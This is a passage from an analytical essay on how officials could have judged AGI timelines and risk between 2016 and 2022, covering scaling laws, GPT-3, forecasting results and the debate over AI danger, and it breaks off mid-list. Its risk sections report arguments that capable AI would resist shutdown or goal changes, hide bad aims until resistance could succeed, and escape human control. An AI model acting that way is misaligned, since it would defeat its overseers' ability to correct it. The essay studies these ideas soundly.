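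Good evidence supported this reading. Researchers could make an image that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained system labelled with high confidence as a particular object. Success with everyday photographs also did not carry over to medicine. In a cancer study that the White House cited, an AI system misjudged 7.5 per cent of images of lymph node cells, while a human pathologist misjudged 3.5 per cent.

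The sceptics were therefore right that a win at Go was weak evidence about general intelligence. This was a reason to discount AlphaGo as a sign that AGI was near, but it didn't show that AGI was far away. The claim that every application needed its own methods was also starting to look weaker, since deep learning had worked on photographs, speech and Go, although engineers still had to train a separate system for each. A careful official in 2016 should have become slightly less sure that AGI was far away, and could reasonably have done no more than that.

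### 2018 to 2020: more computing power, better predictions

AlexNet, the program that started the rush to deep learning in 2012, took less than a week to train on two graphics cards. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had since grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the rate associated with Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

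More compute does not necessarily produce more intelligence. OpenAI conceded that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of existing algorithms, and listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind most later language models, which its inventors trained with less than a tenth of a petaflop/s-day.

Cost was another reason for doubt. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If spending had to grow tenfold a year along with compute, a $5 million run would become a $500 billion run in five years. Better chips would delay the problem, but sceptics could fairly say that compute could not keep growing that fast. Its growth did slow, though only to about fivefold a year for leading language models since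 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026).

OpenAI concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. It told policymakers that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. The company had an interest in persuading people that large models mattered, but its figures were public and it showed how it had calculated them.

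Officials still lacked a link between compute and performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) supplied one. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, drop the minus sign, and average the results. A model that always predicted the correct token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

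Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^a

Here C is the compute used in training, provided that the developers divide it efficiently between the size of the model and the length of training. The constants, which the researchers fitted to their results, were C₀ = 310 million petaflop/s-days and a = 0.05. For a model trained with 1 petaflop/s-day, the formula gives

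L = 310,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2.66.

With a thousand times as much compute, it gives

L = (310,000,000 ÷ 1,000)^0.05 ≈ 1.88.

In other words, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 7 per cent to about 15 per cent. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, whether the starting point is 1 petaflop/s-day or 100.

Enthusiasts and sceptics could both find support in this. The improvement was regular across eight orders of magnitude of compute, but halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of diminishing returns. They added that the trend must eventually level off, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly, and they expected their formula to fail at or before 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. *Scaling Laws for Linear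 Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that later researchers generally added a constant to the formula to get a better fit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem.

### What the formula left open

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not which abilities the model will have at that loss. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared this smooth improvement to economic growth, which can be steady for decades without showing which technologies will be invented.

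GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, was an example of what they meant. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported on eight models of increasing size, all trained on the same amount of text. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the next largest had 13 billion. By Kaplan's formula, the extra compute should have lowered the loss by only about an eighth. But the 13-billion model got sums with two-digit numbers right about half the time, and anything harder less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80 per cent of three-digit additions and 94 per cent of three-digit subtractions.

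Memorisation doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic results. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions used in the test and found only 17. When GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1.

Other abilities did not appear at all. GPT-3 could not spell a word backwards, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. An official who knew the next model's loss in advance would not have known which of these failures the model would fix, let alone whether a low enough loss would amount to AGI.

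### What GPT-3 changed

OpenAI had already shown in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, its 2019 paper on GPT-2, that a model trained only to predict web text also learned to do other tasks. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. A sceptic could still dismiss this result as a curiosity, because GPT-2 scored more than 35 points below the best system.

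GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger and much harder to dismiss. Its users could give it a new task by typing an instruction and perhaps a few dozen examples, without retraining it. Brown and colleagues report that it:

- answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia test, slightly more than the best system that could look things up
- scored 65 per cent on multiple-choice analogies from an American college entrance exam, where the average applicant scored 57
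- wrote short news articles that people told apart from real ones only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50

Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, using Kaplan's rule of six calculations per parameter per token and 300 billion tokens. The trend in loss held almost exactly over another two orders of magnitude of compute, a range over which few earlier extrapolations in AI had held.

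GPT-3's results were also strong evidence against one sceptical argument. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had argued that year that enlarging models and datasets by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", citing a test called LAMBADA, in which a system reads a passage and supplies the last word. Doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 beat the record by 8 points when given no examples and by 18 when given a few. Bisk and colleagues also thought that a system could not learn enough about the world from text alone, and the LAMBADA results did not settle that.

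Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, partly agreed with the sceptics. They wrote that it had been trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, that it contradicted itself in long passages, and that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. They expected that scaling up text prediction alone would probably reach a limit and that developers would have to combine it with other methods. Given these statements from its developers, officials should not have concluded that GPT-3 was nearly AGI.

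Officials could have learned all of this without reading the technical papers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Stanford digest for general readers, explained that the increase in scale had led to "surprising behavior" mostly absent from GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from scaling alone, and several expected much larger models to have more of them.

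### Testing GPT-3 against the White House milestones

Researchers at the White House workshops had suggested that broader tasks, a single method replacing several, and transfer learning would be signs of approaching AGI. They chose these signs four years before GPT-3, so nobody could have picked them to suit it.

GPT-3 was a clear but partial success on breadth. One system could translate, answer trivia questions, do arithmetic and write news stories, and OpenAI tested it on more than 40 benchmarks. But it worked only with text and could not move physical objects, unlike the cleaning robot the researchers had imagined.

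Language researchers once designed a separate system for each task. By 2018 they could start from a shared model, but they still had to retrain it for each task on thousands of examples or more. GPT-3 could often perform a task without this retraining, which weakened the White House's reason for thinking that narrow systems could not become general. However, the change was confined to language, and specialised systems still beat GPT-3 on many tests.

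Transfer learning, the use of one skill to pick up another quickly, is the hardest to judge. GPT-3 translated markedly better when its prompt included a single example, even though OpenAI had not trained it specifically to translate. But 7 per cent of its training text was in languages other than English, and Brown and colleagues accepted that it must have learned to translate from that text. The example probably triggered a skill it already had. Brown and colleagues thought it was more likely learning something new when it unscrambled words or used an invented word in a sentence, but they could not be sure.

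An official following the 2016 advice should therefore have revised their view in 2020. GPT-3 plainly merited one of the reports to senior officials that the White House had recommended. The main weakness of the advice on milestones was that it set no thresholds, so a determined sceptic could always answer that the tasks were not yet broad enough.

An official could have started from the 2016 survey's median answer of a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 20 years, which is odds of 1 to 9, and revised it when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. If a system like GPT-3 was twice as likely to appear by then if HLMI was coming within those 20 years as if it was not, the odds would become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Nobody could measure that factor of two. A sceptic who chose 1.2 would get 12 per cent, and an enthusiast who chose 4 would get 31 per cent. All three would still think HLMI would probably take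 longer than 20 years, but only the sceptic could keep giving much the same advice as in 2016.

### 2022: the forecasters fall behind

The official advice in 2021 was still calm. *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2021) summarises the findings of the second panel convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. The panel reported substantial progress, including systems whose writing was hard to distinguish from a person's, but it did not foresee superintelligent machines taking over the world. It also noted that the long-promised self-driving cars were not yet widely used.

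Self-driving cars were the sceptics' best example. Well-funded developers had worked on them for years, but systems that did well in ordinary traffic were still not reliable enough for the rare situations in which people get killed. Anyone who had extrapolated from the early demonstrations would have been badly wrong. This slow progress from impressive to dependable was a good reason to expect a delay between a striking language model and a machine that could do most jobs.

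Progress in language, though, sped up. Early in 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on people's judgements of good and bad answers so that it would follow instructions. The company's testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues had suggested training on human feedback as one way to get past the limits of text prediction.

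Researchers also found that language models solved more problems if the prompt showed them how to write out their reasoning first. Even adding "Let's think step by step" helped, as the updated version of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. This was a problem for anyone monitoring AI, because a model could have abilities that its developers did not yet know how to use.

The best evidence on whether informed people could keep up with all this came from a forecasting contest. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group paid forecasters to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. One of them, MATH, consists of competition problems for high-school students. A computer science PhD student had scored about 75 per cent on it, and the best AI system 6.9 per cent. The first results fell due on 30 June 2022:

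| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in specialist subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. In ten months AI had almost reached the 52 per cent that the forecasters had forecast for June 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, said progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. He had expected even slower progress than the forecasters had, and he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted less accurately than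 they did, though no one had recorded researchers' predictions in advance.

There are reasons for caution about this result. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasters would have looked better if it had come out a day later. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and the contest website limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, made without that website, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Its forecasters put the chance of a score above 50 per cent by 2026 at only about one in four.

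AI did not beat expectations everywhere. A review of AI forecasts published by Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Sceptics could reasonably say that benchmarks are well-defined problems with clear scoring, unlike most work. In Steinhardt's contest, AI fell short of forecasts only on the altered images, which test the brittleness that sceptics had pointed out in 2016. This supported their doubts about how soon AI would be dependable, but it was not reassuring about danger, because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its reliability.

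By late 2022, an official still had no proof that AGI was near. But the official had less reason to trust an expert's assurance that a particular ability was many years away, because careful forecasters had just been wrong by years about one they could define exactly. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the evidence should have moved someone who began with the sceptics' view.

| Date | Public evidence | How far it should have moved a careful non-expert |
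|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | Image recognition better than people's on one measure; AlphaGo | Slightly: less certainty about a long wait, but no reason to expect AGI soon |
| End of 2020 | Growth in compute; the scaling law; GPT-3 | Considerably: perhaps double the earlier chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and enough to ask for new advice |
| End of 2022 | InstructGPT; Minerva; the missed forecasts | Further: little trust in confident claims that an ability is far off, though the date of AGI remained very uncertain |

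## The arguments for taking the risk seriously and the sceptics' replies

Officials could use trends in capability to estimate when AGI might arrive, but the trends were little help in judging whether it would be dangerous. Nobody had an AGI to test before 2023, so officials had to rely mainly on arguments about the danger. Most of these arguments were short and needed no mathematics.

### The case in five premises

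The case for worry grew over about sixty years, and no one author supplied all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People can build AGI, and probably superintelligence after it.
2. They may do so before governments have had time to prepare.
3. The machine's objectives may differ from what people intended.
4. A capable machine has reasons to resist correction, whatever its objective.
5. If people lose control of such a machine, they may never get it back.

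The worry about objectives goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that makers will always control their machines because machines can produce only what people put into them. Draughts programs could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine acts too fast for people to step in, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

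The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thought an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes this condition in full. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

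Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied the argument about resistance in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he warned that an AI system with harmless goals may still do harm. He illustrated it in a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so by its own standards it should prevent that. It should also stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. And it should acquire computers and energy to play better.

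Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out two theses that he later made central to *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom qualified the first thesis by noting that it concerns which minds are possible, not which are easy for engineers to build. He qualified the second by noting that an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its own goals, for example to win a partner's trust.

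In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell used these ideas to criticise his own field. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will always leave something out. He thought people could no more switch off a superintelligent machine than they could beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

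The argument assumes less about timing than many critics supposed. Dafoe and Russell quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was near. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, told readers of the World Economic Forum article that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted work to begin because they thought making such AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, and they were concerned that the AI might arrive first.

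### From premises to a probability

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on a similar argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. He asked how likely it was that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the steps above it had happened:

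| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
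| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had given a higher figure in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI whose aims conflict with people's at about one in ten over the next hundred years. He started from the view, common among experts, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His figure therefore implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if that happens. Leaving out the first step of Carlsmith's 2021 estimate gives an equivalent figure of about 8 per cent, though over a shorter period. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or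 too low.

Neither man had measured anything. Carlsmith called his estimate unstable and said it moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also pointed out that he discussed AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who were "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can produce too low an estimate. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and six steps at 80 per cent each come to only 26 per cent. When judging a later step, they may also fail to take full account of the earlier ones having already happened, which would often make the later step more likely. Catastrophe might also come by a route that skips a step, so Carlsmith treated the product of his estimates as a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he was considering.

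Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objected to how Carlsmith divided up the problem. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that asking what must go wrong may make the risk look smaller than asking what must go right. For example, if catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80 per cent, its probability is 33 per cent. If safety requires five things to go right, each with the same probability, the probability of catastrophe is 67 per cent.

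Estimating the conclusion directly is the opposite error. A vivid story about rebellious machines may seem likely as a whole because the listener hasn't noticed how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith was also generally suspicious of detailed visions of the future, which he thought usually turned out wrong. An official should therefore not have treated his 5 per cent as a measurement. The estimates for each step were more useful than the overall figure, because a sceptic could say which one was wrong and by how much.

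### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He was disputing the premise about timing, but the comparison also suggests that people can't usefully plan for a place nobody has reached.

The history of AI partly supported Ng. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Officials who had heard similar promises had reason to discount new ones.

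Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also thought Mars was a poor comparison, since no one was moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

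*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives examples of eminent scientists who were too sceptical. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These examples show that confident denials can be wrong, but not how often, because people remember such mistakes and rarely record the cases in which sceptics were right.

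The asteroid analogy is a better reply, but it depends on how long preparation takes, which nobody knew. Muehlhauser conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of research. He also thought the world might cooperate to solve them, as it had with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Ng's argument therefore supports the answer "not yet". It is weaker support for the claim that nothing useful can be done, because by 2016 Bostrom and others had given the White House a list of research problems people could start on. Early work might still be wasted if AGI turned out to be very different from what researchers had imagined.

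### The gap between narrow and general AI

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in 2017 that people mistake a machine's performance for competence. A person who describes a photograph as showing people playing frisbee also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one, but a program may produce the same caption without any of this knowledge. Observers who assume the program has it will greatly overestimate what else the program can do.

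Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related point in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She thought researchers were wrong to assume that each success in narrow AI was a step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who likened this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She thought common sense was the missing ingredient and that researchers had little idea how to supply it.

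These are serious objections to the premise about timing, and in 2016 the evidence largely supported them. GPT-3's range of abilities made them less persuasive from 2020. Neither objection gives a reason why machines could never become general.

Some people did claim that superintelligence was impossible. The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complained that the panel gave no argument or evidence for this, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. His complaint is a little unfair, since the sentence was about robots "in the movies" and may not have been about every possible machine. But an official could not have relied on the panel's claim, because the panel had not explained it.

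Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence consists of many different abilities. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide to do.

Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids much of this dispute. The systems he describes need only surpass people at some of the tasks that bring power. A machine that was bad at folding laundry could still be dangerous if it were good enough at strategy, persuasion and hacking. General intelligence therefore matters less to the question of risk than many sceptics assumed, although planning in the real world may itself require a good deal of common sense.

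### Intelligence and the wish for power

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, denied that machines would resist people. He wrote that AIs would not have destructive emotions such as jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them", and he said the same of an instinct for self-preservation. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On this view, people desire status and survival because of evolution, but engineers design machines and need not give them these desires.

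Bostrom agreed with most of this. He had warned against expecting human motives in machines, and wrote that an artificial mind need not care about its own survival for its own sake. The disagreement is over whether a machine would try to survive as a means to its other goals. As Russell put it, a machine avoids "death" because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". LeCun's point is therefore a good reply to fears based on *The Terminator*, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's example of the chess robot.

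*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on the website of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, made a better objection. It argued that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches through chess moves. Disabling its off switch is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to consider it.

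This is right about AlphaGo and every other chess or Go program of the time. Omohundro's example works only if the robot has a model of the world that includes itself, its switch and the people nearby. The argument that a machine would resist being switched off therefore depends on whether people will build machines that plan in the real world. Carlsmith thought they probably would, because such machines would be useful, but he gave a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build them even once it was possible.

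Brooks and Mitchell also doubted the premise about objectives. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Mitchell has said that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. They have a point, since an intelligent assistant, unlike the literal-minded genie of fairy tales, should be able to work out what its owner meant.

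The pessimists replied that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. Carlsmith imagined a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing but would not change its goal. This reply assumes, without showing, that engineers will give the machine the wrong goal. They might find it easier to give the right goal to a machine that understands people well. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's judgements in 2022, was an early sign that developers could make a system follow their intentions more closely, though it did not show that the method would work for a machine more capable than the people judging it.

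Philosophers have since found that instrumental convergence is weaker than Bostrom suggested. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would lean towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but thought this gave at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe was the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

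These objections support the claim that catastrophe is improbable, so they matter more to the question of risk than arguments that AGI is distant. If they are right, AGI might be safe even if it comes soon. But they lower the probability of catastrophe without eliminating it, because they show only that a machine would not necessarily resist people. Few people considered these objections calmly at the time. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members standing up red in the face and screaming at him.

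### Fixing problems as they arise

Many sceptics expected engineers to deal with dangers as they appeared, as they had with cars and aircraft. Oren Etzioni, later a critic of Bostrom, gave a reason for this optimism in 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe". A company that sold dangerous machines would lose customers and face lawsuits, so it would have a strong reason to fix them. Pinker likewise relied on the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off.

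This argument disputes the premise that a loss of control would be irreversible. Russell answered Pinker that a safety culture consists of people who point out what might go wrong, so it can't be a reason to stop them. He also cited Chernobyl and Fukushima, and noted that in the two decades to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. He meant this to show that an industry that neglects safety destroys its own benefits. The example also supports the sceptics, because it shows that societies react strongly to accidents, but an AI accident might not be one they could recover from.

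Carlsmith thought they probably would. He expected "a good number of warning shots" before a really serious failure. Even on the assumption that power-seeking systems were much easier to build than safe ones, his figures imply about a three-in-four chance that humanity would keep some power. He had several reasons for not putting it higher:

- A system with long-term aims might behave well until resistance was likely to succeed, so tests would not reveal the problem.
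- Safe systems might cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage.
- Progress might be so fast that people had little time to learn from early failures.

Good's intelligence explosion matters most to the last of these. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper he first circulated in 2022. He argued that improvements generally become harder to find as a field advances, and that physical limits and bottlenecks would slow a machine's attempts to improve itself. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes. But Carlsmith had deliberately not relied on an explosion, and he thought a slower process could also end badly if nobody solved the underlying technical problem.

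*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the sceptics' reasoning as formal arguments. One of them is that people would pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster, such as building a superintelligence or giving it access to weapons, and could stop at any of them. Pinker had made the same point in 2019, when he wrote that there was a straightforward way to deal with a computer that threatened everyone: "don't build one".

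Swoboda and colleagues accept that choices made before a superintelligence exists could prevent disaster, but they doubt that later choices would, because a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably obtain resources and avoid shutdown. That reply partly follows from the definition of superintelligence, and a sceptic could answer that engineers would first have to work with many weaker machines. Pinker's advice about superintelligence, "Don't build one", would require somebody to decide when to apply it and to persuade competing companies and countries to obey.

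Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct another argument, that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so societies can reduce those failings and need not study superintelligence separately. They object that if every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing, the argument is true but empty. Officials would still need to know which failings could lead to the worst outcomes, which would require someone to study those outcomes.

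The sceptics' most reasonable argument that the danger is improbable rests on confidence in engineers. It is also an argument for having people who watch for problems and know how to fix them, as the AAAI recognised in 2016.

### Distraction from present harms

In October 2016, the month of the White House report, the researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. One of their examples was software that American judges used to assess whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as it did white defendants.

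Crawford and Calo's argument is about priorities and does not require denying any of the five premises. It would hold even if superintelligence were a real danger, provided that attention to it displaced something more valuable. On its own, the argument supports neither "improbable" nor "not yet", and an official would still need some estimate of the distant risk to compare it with the harm being done now.

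Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of such a distraction. They point out that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. They concede there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Their evidence also comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show what would have happened in 2016. But the official reports of those earlier years dealt overwhelmingly with jobs, privacy, bias and other immediate concerns, which is reassuring on this point.

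### What a lay official could have learned

Even experts could not have settled whether a capable machine would resist correction, because they had no such machine to experiment on. But an official with no technical training could still have noticed whether each sceptic was arguing about when such machines would arrive or about whether they would be dangerous. Nick Jennings's comments to MPs about existing techniques were relevant only to the timing, and LeCun's point about emotions was relevant only to the risk.

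A good question for any witness would therefore have been which premise he rejected and how sure he was. Carlsmith's figures show why the degree of confidence matters. Suppose an official in 2021 kept Carlsmith's other estimates but sided with the sceptics on timing, and cut the chance that dangerous systems would be possible by 2070 from 65 to 20 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from about 5 to 1.6 per cent. If the official instead accepted that safe machines would be fairly easy to build, and cut the chance that they would be hard to build from 40 to 5 per cent, it would fall to 0.6 per cent. Accepting both arguments would bring it down to 0.2 per cent.

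To reach a much lower estimate of the risk, the official would have needed a sceptic who was almost certain of at least one argument and could explain why. The researchers' own forecasts varied too widely for anyone to be that certain that advanced AI was far off. The certainty would have had to come from the arguments about motives or engineering, which the sceptics usually made in a sentence or two.

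## When a non-expert should defer, and whether AI researchers qualified

An official who could not judge the arguments about AGI could still try to judge the people making them. Governments do this routinely. A transport minister does not check an engineer's calculations before reopening a bridge, and few people would call that unreasonable. Philosophers disagree about how the minister should use the engineer's opinion, and about how she should choose between two engineers who contradict each other.

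### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). In her view, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against believing it, not just add to them. She calls this the pre-emption thesis. It applies when the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

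The main argument for it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an expert makes fewer mistakes than the minister. If she weighs his opinion against her own, hers will sometimes win, and in those cases she will go on making mistakes at her old rate. She does best if she follows him every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which the subject has to guess whether a green or a red light will flash next. If green flashes 75 per cent of the time, rats learn to choose green always and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about 75 per cent of occasions, which makes them right only

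0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's opinion is always evidence to be weighed, as a jury would weigh it. Someone who sets aside all her own reasons can't notice when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim may show that the speaker is no authority, but recognising a claim as outrageous involves weighing it. Lackey also points out that a person can follow a reliable expert every time without setting her own reasons aside, because the expert's word may outweigh them. She would do better still by following the expert except when she knew he was wrong.

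Her objection most relevant to governments is that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. The White House and both parliamentary committees heard qualified people contradict one another. Officials also have to defend their decisions in public. *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, an article about English courts, argues that only a weak kind of deference is appropriate wherever reliance on experts can be publicly justified.

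A complete novice may have nothing to weigh against an expert's opinion. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Lackey replies that the layperson may know a good deal about the expert's reliability even if she knows nothing about his subject. Zagzebski's view also depends on such knowledge. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even a thermometer as an authority. People trust thermometers because they have checked them, but an AI researcher's opinion about AGI was much harder to check.

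### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. By a novice he means someone with no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to settle the dispute. He suggests five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert offers
- the number of other experts who agree with each
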